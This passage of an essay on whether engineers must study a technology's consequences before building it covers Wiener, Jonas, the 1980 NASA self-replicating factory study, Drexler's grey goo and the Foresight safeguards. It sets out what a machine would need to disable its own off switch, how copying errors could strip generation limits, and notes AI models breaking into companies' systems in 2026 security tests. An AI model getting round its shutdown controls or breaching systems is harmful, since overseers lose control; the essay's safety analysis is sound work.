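- If they double every 3 hours, the factor is 2^(72/3) = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216.

Suppose people take 72 hours to notice that a system is copying itself. If the copies double every 3 hours, there will be about two million times as many by then as if they doubled every 24 hours. Noticing in 36 hours would reduce the faster system's total, starting from one copy, from 2²⁴ (about 17 million) to 2¹² (4,096). Slowing the copying so that it doubles every 6 hours would have the same effect, and a designer can often do that more easily than an operator can learn to notice sooner, for instance by making every copy wait for a person's approval.

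The formula overstates the number of copies after a long delay, because copies eventually run out of computers, materials or food. It also assumes that people notice after a fixed time, although sixteen million copies are easier to notice than eight. If copies double every 3 hours, an alarm goes off at 100 copies, and people need another 6 hours to act, they will face 400 copies. A good alarm therefore removes most of the problem, provided that someone knew beforehand what it should detect.

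The bottle factory makes the same number of bottles every day, so a six-month delay means six months' worth of bottles. Wiener's point about information holds for any fast machine, but delay is far more dangerous when the machine can copy itself.

### Does the argument hold?

Samuel thought Wiener had misunderstood the machine, and replied in *Science* four months later that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints extracts in which he argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

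Samuel may well be right about the will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it. A consequence can follow strictly from someone's instructions and still surprise them, just as a theorem follows from its axioms before anyone has proved it. Samuel's own account of why he lost to his checkers program supports Wiener, because it is very nearly Wiener's premise about speed. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article on the fears that computers aroused, reports that Samuel insisted the program used no information or techniques that a person couldn't know. He said it won because it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years.

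Samuel had a better objection. He told Burck that people could improve machine intelligence only by understanding thinking better themselves, and that their control would grow with their understanding. If so, understanding would keep pace with performance without anyone insisting on it. This was reasonable to believe about programs whose rules people wrote by hand, but it fits badly with current AI models, which get their abilities from training. Samuel's checkers program was already a small step toward training, since it determined its own weights.

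How badly a machine can surprise its makers depends on what it can do. However original its play, the checkers program could only move pieces on a board. Engineers can limit surprises by limiting the actions available to a machine, even if they can't predict which one it will take.

Builders also have some choice about speed. A machine that waits for a person before each step goes no faster than the person. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless there were a handle he could grab. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting it, so the feedback "goes through us". The danger increases when the designer builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Putting a person back in the loop slows the machine, and speed was often the reason for building it.

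Wiener was less convincing about failsafe devices. An engineer who knows that a pump may break can design it to empty itself rather than explode, but Wiener thought this technique had very little value against a danger nobody had recognised. That is true of a device made for one kind of failure. But a machine that stops every hour unless someone renews its permission also limits the damage from failures nobody thought of. This safeguard fails if the machine can do the harm within an hour, or if the person renewing the permission can't see that anything is wrong.

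Wiener wrote that people must get the purpose right beforehand when they cannot interfere because the action is "so fast and irrevocable". Many machines are not like that. A company that releases a product to ten customers before releasing it to a thousand learns from the ten and can still change the product. People can also correct some errors afterwards. The bottle maker is ruined, but the next owner can program the factory to check the stockroom. In such cases people can manage with what Wiener later called "tentative foresight", looking ahead a certain distance, acting, and looking again.

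However, a gradual release reveals only the consequences that appear on a small scale. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener remarked that automation made it easy to build a factory able to produce more than the whole market could consume. In a trial at a tenth of its capacity, that factory might sell everything it made. Similarly, when one firm automates, its former workers can look for jobs at other firms, so a single case doesn't show how much unemployment will follow when all of them automate together. A self-replicating organism poses a different problem, since the first release may be the only one that anybody controls.

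A machine doesn't always need a complete statement of its purpose. Wiener doubted that linguists could write down rules for a good translation in the foreseeable future. He suggested that an expert translator should teach the machine by correcting it, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils, and that an expert should stay on the staff afterwards. This is a sensible way to handle a purpose that people recognise but can't define. It works for translation because the expert can catch a bad translation before anyone uses it.

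Wiener's demand for a correct purpose covers fewer machines than it first appears to, because builders can learn by using a machine if its errors are reversible, show up in small trials and develop slowly enough for someone to respond. But before they rely on the machine, they still have to study whether it meets all three conditions.

Understanding does not always have to keep up with performance. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. They had good evidence of what it did, and for most purposes that was enough. Tests can stand in for an explanation when the conditions of use are similar to those of the tests. They are a weaker substitute when a machine goes on learning in use, because it is then no longer quite the machine that the engineers tested.

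Wiener wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in a person's life, and that a scientist's forward look at history is "only limitedly achievable". Nobody could therefore meet a duty to predict correctly. Wiener instead asked scientists to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where their new powers might lead. They can do that, but it is hard to check, because anybody can claim to have imagined the consequences. To make the duty enforceable, builders would have to produce something other people can inspect, such as a list of the failures they considered and the results of the tests they ran.

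### Why engineers and researchers?

If somebody must do this work before building starts, it could be someone other than the builders. People usually give three reasons for assigning it to the builders.

Builders are said to owe this study partly because they know things that others don't. Someone who sees that a bridge is down ought to warn approaching drivers, even if he had nothing to do with the collapse. Wiener thought the public's attitude to machines came from an imperfect understanding of how they worked, so the public couldn't be expected to raise the alarm. This argument supports a duty to investigate and inform, but it doesn't give engineers the authority to decide what happens next. It applies equally to knowledgeable critics who have never built anything.

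Builders also help create the danger. Wiener wrote in 1948 that those who had contributed to cybernetics were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable". By ordinary moral standards, people who create a risk owe more than people who merely know about one. But thousands of people may contribute to one machine, and each can truthfully say that it would have existed without them. Wiener noticed that people faced with a dangerous decision like to make such excuses, placing the responsibility on chance, on their superiors, or on a machine that seems objective and that they don't fully understand. If everyone who shares in the work may use such excuses, nobody on a large project is obliged to examine it. It makes more sense to hold the organisation responsible for the study, and to hold individuals responsible for their part of the work and for reporting what they find.

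Finally, builders can change the design. A customer can decline to buy the photoelectric car, but only its designers can put in the handle. Their power is greatest early on, which is one half of the control dilemma. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, in *ECHO*, a method for anticipating harms from AI, similarly say that as an AI project advances, people commit resources to it and have fewer chances to make fundamental changes. An employed engineer may have little of this power, since a manager can overrule him. In that case, much of the duty passes to the manager.

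In a small laboratory, the same few people have the knowledge, do the work and control the design. In a large company or a government programme, different people may fill these roles. An investor who can stop a project without understanding it could not do the study alone, and neither could a former researcher who understands it but has no power over it.

### Hans Jonas and the duty to know

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that a duty to foresee consequences follows from technological power itself. In *The concept of responsibility* (1981), he outlined the argument as a syllogism: technology has decisively changed the nature and scope of human action, and ethics must match the kinds of action it governs, so people must review their ethical theory and revise it if necessary.

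According to Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, earlier ethics dealt with people who lived at the same time and met as neighbours, friends or enemies. The good or harm in an act lay close to the act, so an ordinary person of good will knew enough to behave well. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a careful, well-intentioned act. People had little power over the distant future and needed little knowledge of it.

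Modern technology changed this, Jonas argued, because its effects spread across the planet, last for generations, accumulate and often can't be reversed. Each change also alters the conditions for the next, so past experience becomes a poor guide. Knowledge therefore becomes "a prime duty", and people need enough of it to match the reach of their actions. But Jonas thought they could never have enough, because the ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives people power. Recognising their ignorance is thus part of the duty. He wrote that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint, which he called the "second best to the possession of wisdom itself".

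One objection is that nobody knows all the consequences of restraint either, and the consequences of leaving a medicine undeveloped include deaths. Jonas treated ignorance about acting differently from ignorance about restraint because of how much was at stake. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that people must never make the existence of "man as a whole" a stake in the hazards of action. A society that wrongly delays a medicine can still correct its mistake, which is impossible after extinction.

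This is a good reason for caution about a machine that might end humanity, but almost none for a bottle factory. It also requires some evidence that the stakes are that high. Anyone can describe how a new invention might lead to extinction, and if a description were enough, nobody could build anything. Builders would still have to study how the catastrophe might happen and whether each step was credible.

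Jonas admitted that he couldn't fully justify his principle. He wrote that a person who sacrifices the future for the present doesn't contradict himself, and that the obligation to keep humanity going can have only a metaphysical basis. He thought modern science had destroyed the foundations for such a basis. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. Even if his problem remains unsolved, builders can owe prior study to people already alive, on the familiar principle that nobody should expose others to serious danger without looking into it first. Jonas's problem matters for harms that would begin only after everyone now living is dead.

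Jonas is also hard to cite in support of putting the duty on engineers, because he addressed his principle to public policy. He did so because only collective action has effects on the scale that worried him. Still, a government that owes its citizens foresight about self-copying machines will probably seek it first from the people who know how to make them.

### What the duty looks like in practice

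Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten turned this kind of duty into a framework for research projects in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). It has four parts:

- Anticipation means asking "what if?" systematically and exploring several plausible outcomes, without claiming to predict which will happen.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments, including what they don't know and why they want the project to succeed.
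- Inclusion means bringing in members of the public and others whom the work may affect, early enough for them to influence the questions.
- Responsiveness means being able to change direction because of what people have learned.

Wiener asked for anticipation and practised some reflexivity. He had also tried inclusion by taking his warning about automatic factories to a trade union. The other three change nothing without responsiveness, because a team can anticipate, reflect and consult at length and then build exactly what it had planned.

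The three authors developed the framework partly through their work with SPICE, a British project on cooling the climate by putting particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers wanted to test a balloon and a hose about a kilometre long by spraying water, which was physically harmless. The research council funding them required the project to pass an outside panel's review first, and the panel considered how the public might see the test and what it might lead to, as well as its safety. The council then postponed the test so that the team could do more work on these questions. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on related technology, which a safety check on the balloon would not have revealed.

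Tantalaki and colleagues offer a way to combine anticipation and inclusion. They write short scenarios in which an AI system for hiring or for diagnosing disease goes wrong, for instance because its training data left out part of the population. They ask people and a language model which harms could follow, then group the harms by who would suffer them. The method can be used before a system is fully designed. But it records which harms people find plausible, and these may never occur even if a group agrees on them.

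### Shouldn't society decide?

Critics of this duty object that builders represent nobody. If a machine may change everyone's work or put everyone in danger, its makers have no more right than anyone else to decide whether the risk is worth taking. This seems right as an objection to builders making the decision, but it doesn't count against their doing the study, because the public can't make an informed decision without knowing what the machine can do.

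Jonas pointed out that leaving the decision to society also has a weakness. Elected governments respond to people who can vote, complain and organise. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote, and by the time future people can complain, those responsible will be gone. Builders don't represent future people either, but a study can at least show legislators long-term effects that nobody is pressing them to consider.

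Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, doubted that anyone could decide to stop developing computer technology. In U.S. News & World Report's coverage, he compared it to a river, which people can control with dams but cannot keep from the sea. He added that nobody would ban knives because some people kill with them. Wiener, in the same coverage, agreed that the knowledge was irreversible but said people did not have to use it at once. "More than once, advance has been restrained in the past," he said, giving the example of new weapons, which people could make without using immediately.

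Fano's comparison supports prior study, perhaps more strongly than he intended. Engineers survey a river before they build a dam, and they try to finish the dam before a flood. A knife is a poor comparison for these technologies because it cannot learn or copy itself.

### Engineers as forecasters

Engineers have a poor record of predicting progress in machine intelligence. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck found that he still held this view in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Samuel was too optimistic in one prediction and too pessimistic in another in the same article. He thought businessmen might be discussing problems with computers, almost as they did with employees, in about twenty years, which was roughly forty years too early. He also thought that anyone building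 a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Wiener's predicted dates were no more accurate. In the 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he expected computers to use memory substances like those in genes within a decade or so. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) identified other mistakes. Wiener had thought computers would be unable to store and process information, which became their main use. The automatic factory he expected had still not fully arrived. Samuel concluded that Wiener's later fears had been "largely unjustified" and called them an almost paranoid obsession.

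Samuel gave his verdict early, when computers could do little of what Wiener had feared. In 2026 AI models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, which is much closer to what Wiener described. Wiener was wrong about when learning machines would arrive and what form they would take, but his account of how they might go wrong, by pursuing a stated goal at the expense of the intended one, has held up better.

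That difference suggests asking engineers how a machine could fail. They have a real advantage in working that out, but little or none in predicting when the machine will arrive or what employers, voters and armies will do with it. Wiener sometimes seemed to know this. When the interviewer asked him for examples of automation that people had used unintelligently, he answered that it was not his field.

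Tantalaki and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may narrow the range of harms under consideration, while lay people notice everyday consequences that the experts missed. Engineers still have a duty to study their machine, because anyone who builds it is already relying on a forecast that things will turn out well, and a study at least exposes that forecast to criticism.

### An interest in the answer

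Builders want to build, which makes them questionable judges of whether they should. Wiener described the same problem among forecasters of nuclear war. Nobody had experienced such a war, so every estimate was conjecture and could come out low without anyone lying. People who predicted the least damage could present themselves as patriots. If a nuclear war would simply destroy both sides, generals would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose an ideal market, since each missile can be used only once.

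Self-interest makes builders careful about some things. The owner of the bottle factory loses money if the bottles don't sell, so he has good reason to study the market. He has much less reason to study what becomes of the workers he dismisses. Outside study is therefore most valuable where the harm would fall on people other than the builder. Critics have interests too, since an alarming report may bring them attention or funds. Wiener wanted an independent study of systems that combine people and machines, with no bias for or against machines, and he thought such a study had already begun.

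Excluding builders from the study would remove their bias, but it would also remove most of the evidence. It is better to let them investigate and have people with nothing to gain check their findings.

### Who should do what

Taken together, the objections are good reasons to divide the work.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what the system can do and how it could fail | The builders | They know it best and have access to it |
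| Repeat the important tests and look for failures the builders missed | Engineers with no stake in the result | The builders gain from a favourable answer |
| Work out the effects on jobs, power and daily life | Social scientists, with people whom the system would affect | Engineers have no special skill at this |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | A public authority that can say no | The risk falls on people who did not choose it |
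| Change or stop the design | The builders | Nobody else can do it as early |

To do their share of the study, the builders have to do more than hand over a report. Outside engineers can check a system only if its builders give them access, time and an honest account of what went wrong in development. Social scientists need to know what the machine will be able to do and roughly what it will cost, or they will study the effects of a machine unlike the one being built. Some of this information may be dangerous to publish, particularly for a self-replicating system, so the builders may have to share it only with a few trusted people.

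The authority is the part most likely to be missing. A design can exist for years before any law covers it, and a government may have no one who understands it. The builders then make the decision themselves, whether or not they think they are entitled to, and going ahead counts as a decision. They can still describe the danger publicly and ask someone else to take over the decision. Until someone does, Jonas's case for restraint applies if they have found a credible way the system could cause large-scale, irreversible harm.

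## Self-replicating machines studied before anyone could build them

In the summer of 1980, four people in Santa Clara, California, designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon, though nobody could have built it at the time. They then asked what such machines might do to the people who built them. NASA paid for the work, briefly sponsoring something close to the study that Wiener had asked scientists to do. A longer inquiry, into machines that would build things molecule by molecule, became widely known in 1986. Its main author later decided that the most dangerous feature of his design was unnecessary.

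### Who made the NASA study

In 1979 a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. The group estimated that machines that only made solar cells would need 6,000 years, while machines that first made more machines would need less than 20. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, promoted the idea of self-replicating machines in a speech that September, and NASA decided to fund a ten-week summer study of automation in space.

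According to Freitas and Merkle, the study's leaders informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines, which were more controversial than the other topics. Frosch joined the discussions in the third week and insisted that somebody examine such machines. Four participants then formed a new team, with under eight weeks to judge whether the factory could work and whether it was desirable. Richard Laing of the University of Michigan led the team, which included Robert Freitas and two NASA employees, Rodger Cliff and Georg von Tiesenhausen. Three of the four had already published work on self-replicating machines, so they were well qualified to judge feasibility, but less obviously suited to judge desirability.

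### The factory

The team's design appeared in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). A 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, would land on the Moon. Robots would unload it, then level the ground and pave it with fused basalt. They would set up a round factory, 120 metres across, on this platform under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots would bring in lunar soil. One part of the factory would separate the soil into usable materials, and other parts would make components and assemble them into machines.

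After one working year of unpacking, the factory could make 100 tons of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. Each working year would take two calendar years, because the team had not chosen a way to store power through the long lunar night.

The team's figures were crude estimates, as it acknowledged. The seed's parts added up to between 63 and 146 tons and would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. The team sized the canopy to supply 1.7 megawatts, so at the top of the range the seed would have needed nearly seven times the planned power.

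A factory can copy itself unaided only if it can provide all the materials, energy and information it needs, a property engineers call closure. Earlier studies of non-replicating space factories had estimated closure at 90 to 96%. The rest, "vitamin parts" such as computer chips and ball bearings, would have to come from Earth. The team treated this mainly as a gap for engineers to close in the long run, although it accepted that importing some parts might be cheaper at first. People who worried about runaway replicators later saw such a gap as a safeguard.

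If each factory builds one copy of itself every working year, the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T−1),

because the first year goes on unpacking. After 11 working years there would be 1,024 factories, able to make 102,400 tons of goods a year. The team also considered what would happen if all the existing factories worked together on each new copy, so that new capacity came into use sooner. Their number would then grow about 2.7 times a year instead of doubling. That looks like a modest improvement, but after 18 working years the cooperating factories could make 3.7 billion tons a year, which was close to the team's figure for the industrial output of all humanity. Factories that worked separately could make 13 million. The team's most striking forecasts assumed the faster rate, and the 18 years would really be 36.

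### What the team said about consequences

The team discussed consequences in section 5.5, but admitted that it had been able to spend relatively little time on them and could often only frame questions. It wrote that readers should regard the section "simply as a blueprint for further study". The questions range from who would own the offspring of a leased factory to whether a self-reproducing machine could have a concept of God.

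The team was more definite about the dangers on Earth. A compact replicator loose on the surface might compete with people for energy and living space, and might smother them in its waste. Even a controlled replicator could cause economic havoc by making free goods. The team thought ordinary automation was also leading toward national industries that needed little human labour, and that the transition would be "excruciatingly painful". Wiener had been giving similar warnings since the 1940s.

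A manufacturer might try to keep control of the technology by selling sterile factories, which the team called "mules". The team expected a black market in kits to make them fertile again, and could not see how any government or company could stop the technology from spreading for long.

The study's main answer was to put the factories on the Moon, where they would have room to multiply and no established human population to compete with. This is a good safeguard against accidents, but it does much less about deliberate use on Earth, which the team encouraged by listing better automation at home among the project's benefits. If a black market in fertility kits couldn't be stopped, the self-replicating part of the technology might not stay on the Moon.

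### How soon would the factory pay for itself?

The team tried to estimate how quickly investors would get their money back. Suppose they spend X dollars on the first factory, and it can make goods each year worth a times X. For 20 years it makes only copies of itself, until its capacity is 1,000 times greater. Its yearly output is then worth 1000aX. Meanwhile, at a yearly rate of inflation I, the original investment has grown to X(1+I)^20. Dividing the investment by the yearly output gives the repayment time in years:

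(1+I)^20 / (1000a).

For a = 1 and I = 10%, this is 6.73/1000 of a year, or about two days. At 50% it is 3,325/1000, or about three years. The team's table includes these results:

| Yearly output as a share of the investment (a) | 0% inflation | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 month | 8 months | 330 years | 100,000 years |
| 0.1 | 4 days | 1 month | 33 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 | 9 hours | 2 days | 3 years | 1,000 years |
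| 10 | 50 minutes | 6 hours | 4 months | 100 years |

All these times begin after the 20 years of growth, so "2 days" means 20 years and 2 days.

The calculation assumes that demand stays the same however much the factories make. The team knew this was unrealistic, warned that producing so many goods would lower prices and profits, and asked economists to study the problem. If a thousandfold increase in output cut prices to a thousandth of their original level, the factory would earn no more than before it grew, and the repayment time at 10% would be 6.7 years instead of two days.

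The team did not mention two further problems. It chose a = 1 because the factory could make its own weight in components each year, but a is a ratio of values, and weight is a poor measure of value. Much of the investment would go on research and launching rockets, and a hundred tons of machinery on the Moon would be worth the amount invested only to someone who wanted machinery there.

The team also called I inflation in one place and treated it as an interest rate in another, but neither reading gives a repayment time of three years. If I is inflation, the price of the factory's goods should rise with other prices, and the repayment time should be nine hours in every column of the third row. If I is interest, it continues to accrue while the factory repays its investors. At 50%, they would be owed 3,325 times their original investment after 20 years. Another year's interest would add 1,663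 times the investment, while the factory would earn only 1,000 times, so it would never repay them unless it kept growing.

The table therefore supports only the conclusion that exponential growth can make up for very poor productivity if the factory works, its products keep their value and interest rates are low. The team did not estimate how likely those conditions were.

### Stopping the copies

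The team proposed two ways to limit the number of factories. Designers could include a generation limit in the instructions each factory passes on, lowering it by one with each copy, so that the last generation builds no more factories. People on Earth could also send a signal to cut off the power. The team expected cutting the power to be comparatively easy, because a factory generates its power centrally, while every cell of an animal produces its own.

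Replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons worried the team more because they might become too numerous to control. The team suggested machines that would become unable to replicate when crowded, and predator machines that would take the others apart. It argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided that they destroyed machines much faster than the machines replicated.

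That works only if the predators start early. Suppose a population of replicators doubles every day and each predator can dismantle ten a day. A hundred predators can hold 1,000 replicators steady. If there are 2,000, another 2,000 appear the next day, the predators dismantle 1,000, and the population keeps growing.

The generation limit has a different weakness, which follows from what the team wrote about machine evolution. If one machine began to neglect its other work to copy itself, its offspring would inherit this behavior and might come to dominate the population. Suppose ordinary factories divide their time between copying and useful work, and double in number every two years. One factory in a thousand has a fault that makes it do nothing but copy itself, so its line doubles every year. After 20 years the ordinary factories have multiplied about a thousandfold and the faulty line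 about a millionfold, so the two are about equally common.

A copying error that deleted the generation limit would spread even more easily, because factories with the limit would stop multiplying when they reached it, while those without it would continue.

The team thought machines might also evolve to favour their own relatives, then to fake the signs of kinship, and then to detect the fakes. This would take many generations of inherited changes and is more speculative than the drift toward copying, which could start with a single error.

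### Could a machine defeat its own off switch?

The team then asked whether anyone could design an off switch that people could always use and the machine could never get around. They had already found reasons to doubt this when they considered building rules of good behaviour into the hardware. A machine that can repair itself can examine and rewire its own components. Leaving the rules out of the machine's stored description of itself would probably not hide them from it, since Laing had shown that a machine could in principle reproduce by inspecting itself.

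Without settling that question, the team asked what would be the simplest machine capable of discovering and disabling a switch inside it. It concluded that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts
- inspecting itself
- writing its own programs
- rebuilding or re-equipping itself, especially if the switch is a physical device

A machine that lacked any one of these probably could not escape being switched off. The team did not know whether all four would be enough, and called the question an urgent subject for research. It offered no proof, and credited the list to a personal communication from Jerry Gravander, who helped coordinate the summer study's technology assessment.

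Even so, the list replaced a vague fear with specific abilities that engineers could look for, much as AI developers now test whether their models can copy themselves. It also exposed a conflict in the team's own design, because the lunar factory would need at least three of the four abilities. To run for years with little human help, it would have to inspect, reprogram and repair itself.

The list applies only to a machine that works out how to defeat its switch. A population of replicators could also lose the switch through copying errors, and people could not turn off the copies that lacked one. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, without forming any concepts.

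People might also decide not to use a switch that still worked. The team asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers or the Social Security Administration, and thought retreating from a widely used technology was often impossible or unwise. It concluded that people must study how to make sure such machines would serve them, as best they could, "prior to their widespread adoption".

### Build now, study alongside

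The first recommendation in the Replicating Systems Concepts Team's *Conclusions and Recommendations* was that NASA immediately begin developing a simple self-replicating system in a laboratory. The last was that NASA start more studies of the social, political, military and economic consequences. The team did not make either recommendation depend on the other or ask for the studies to be finished before construction, and it named no finding that should stop the programme.

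This was reasonable for the laboratory system, in which a robot would have assembled another robot from ready-made circuit boards and joints. The copying would have ended when people stopped supplying the parts. In later stages the robots would have made more and more of the parts themselves, until they needed only raw materials. Each stage would have left people with less to withhold, so the case for finishing a study before starting the next stage would have grown stronger.

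NASA never reached that point. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen proposed a further study, but apparently nothing came of it. Freitas and Merkle suspect institutional resistance and report no sign that anyone rejected the factory because of section 5.5. They credit the original study with inspiring a science fiction novel, a master's thesis and a similar study by the Japanese space agency. The team asked some of the right questions about control more than forty years ago, but its answers did not affect any decision to build.

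### Drexler's warning

While the NASA team had thought mostly about factories, the engineer Eric Drexler was concerned with replicators too small to see. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build products, including more assemblers, with atomic precision. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning that artificial plants with inedible leaves could crowd out real ones, and that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This danger became known as the grey goo problem.

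Bacteria copy themselves very fast, but they have not reduced the biosphere to dust, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler's catastrophe therefore requires a machine that can live on materials found in nature and outcompete organisms that have been evolving for billions of years. He thought this was possible because engineers could use tougher materials and more efficient designs than evolution had found. But he also argued that a sensibly designed assembler would need specially prepared materials and would be "useful but harmless". On this view, the danger would come from a careless or malicious designer.

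He argued against giving up the research, because if one country suppressed it, others would carry on and get ahead. He had warned that dangerous replicators could easily be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", and much of the book is about preparation. He wanted the countries that cared about safety to lead the research and develop defences. He also proposed sealed laboratories where researchers could experiment with assemblers by exchanging information with them, without letting anything physical out. Freitas and Merkle credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

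Joy later expected such defences to fail. Neither man could test his view, since there were no assemblers to defend against.

### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes molecular nanotechnology and studies its risks. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California, where he and others began to draft safety guidelines. Joy took part in a later discussion of the draft and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

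The drafters' central rule was that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". They proposed several ways to build this into a machine. Each can fail, but mostly in different ways:

| Safeguard | How it would work | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial "vitamins" | The machine needs a substance that does not exist in nature | Someone supplies the substance, or gives the machine a way to make it |
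| Broadcast control | The machine can copy itself only while it receives a transmission | Someone else sends the transmission |
| Encrypted instructions | A copying error scrambles the whole plan, so the faulty copy cannot work | Someone who has the key writes a new plan |
| Termination date | The machine stops working after a set time | A copying error removes the date |

Vitamins and broadcast control largely avoid the off-switch problem that had troubled the NASA team. A machine that found and disabled its internal switch would still need something that only people can supply. People could have stopped the lunar factory from copying itself by cancelling shipments of vitamin parts from Earth, even if those parts made up only 4 of the 100 tons in each copy.

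Von Neumann's machine could evolve because some copying errors left its offspring able to reproduce. Encryption counters the drift toward copying by making any error ruin the entire description, so that no altered machine can reproduce. The termination date depends on this protection, since without it the machines most likely to survive would be those that had lost their date.

The drafters also explained why they did not endorse a treaty. They wrote that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that under a 99.99% effective ban, the remaining 0.01% would develop and deploy the technology. They acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides.

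This argument assumes that the 0.01% could succeed without the suppliers, trained staff and published research that a legal industry would provide. It also counts against the voluntary guidelines, because if 99.99% of developers obeyed them, the remaining 0.01% could still build a dangerous replicator. The drafters therefore also needed to claim that developers who followed the rules would produce defences good enough to stop those who didn't. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped draft the guidelines, did claim this. They expected mechanical versions of the existing defences against harmful organisms to work at least as well as the originals. They also wanted the law to prohibit replicators that were not inherently safe, which meant relinquishing one class of design while keeping the rest.

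Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas, became the first company to support the rules in June 2000. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the rules might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later. Companies could support the rules at very little expense because nobody could yet build the machines they covered. That is an advantage of writing rules early, but it also means that their support is weak evidence that they would obey the rules once doing so became expensive.

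The guidelines had a clearer effect on American law. In 2003 the institute's president, Christine Peterson, testified to Congress and advised on a nanotechnology bill, and the guidelines helped to shape an amendment that called for a study of safety. The study survived in a separate clause of the final law, which govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* reproduces, although Freitas and Merkle complained that the law had kept only a study of molecular self-assembly. The clause ordered the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to assess the need for standards or guidelines on self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. Such machines did not exist at the time, and the law did not require anyone to wait for the study's results.

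### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

By then Drexler had stopped recommending the self-replicating machines that had made him famous. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he recalled that further study had shown tiny self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He had described desktop-sized molecular factories in a 1992 technical book. He expected a 10-kilogram factory to turn simple chemicals into 10 kilograms of products within hours. Freitas and Merkle leave self-replication out of medical devices for a similar reason, since a device that doesn't have to copy itself can be smaller, simpler and more effective.

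Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology made the case to a wider audience in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported their finding that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe.

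This is probably the best result that either inquiry produced. Drexler reached it by analysis, before anyone could build an assembler or a desktop factory. It removed the main commercial reason to build dangerous free-living replicators, so banning them would now cost manufacturers almost nothing.

The finding does not protect against someone who wants a weapon, and the paper still described runaway replicators as "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". Most of the social consequences also remain. A desktop factory that can make all its own parts can make another factory, and ten doublings would turn one into 1,024, with a total weight of about 10 tons. They could not spread into a forest and consume it, because somebody would have to supply the chemicals, but they could still put other manufacturers out of business or make weapons for their owners.

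The correction did not reach the public in time to save the subject's reputation. Drexler wrote that popular culture had turned his assemblers into bug-like robots that would eat the world. By his account, researchers who worked on coatings and fine particles avoided any association with these robots, and molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade. The New Atlantis reported that virtually all the federal money for nanotechnology had gone to more ordinary research. Drexler had a personal stake in his account, and another explanation is that some leading scientists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, thought his machines were impossible. Still, his experience suggests that a vivid warning about one design can damage research on safer ones, including research that might show the dangerous design to be unnecessary.

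In its 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, a National Research Council committee examined Drexler's technical analysis of molecular manufacturing, including likely error rates, speed and efficiency. According to Drexler, the committee found that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments.

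## What can be known before a technology exists

The experiments that the National Research Council called for require at least part of a machine, and by the time one exists, people have invested money and careers in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, built a general argument on this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### The control dilemma

To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know that the effects will occur, and they have to be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought they rarely have the knowledge and the power at the same time:

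1. While a technology is new and easy to change, people do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it.
2. By the time they know enough, changing it has become slow and expensive.
3. So at any given time, people lack either the knowledge or the power to control it.

Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change how cars worked and how people used them, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. These problems are now well known, but change is hard because so much else has come to depend on cars. Collingridge called this growing dependence "entrenchment".

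*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. Those activities also entrench the technology, so people who wait for better information lose some of their power to act on it.

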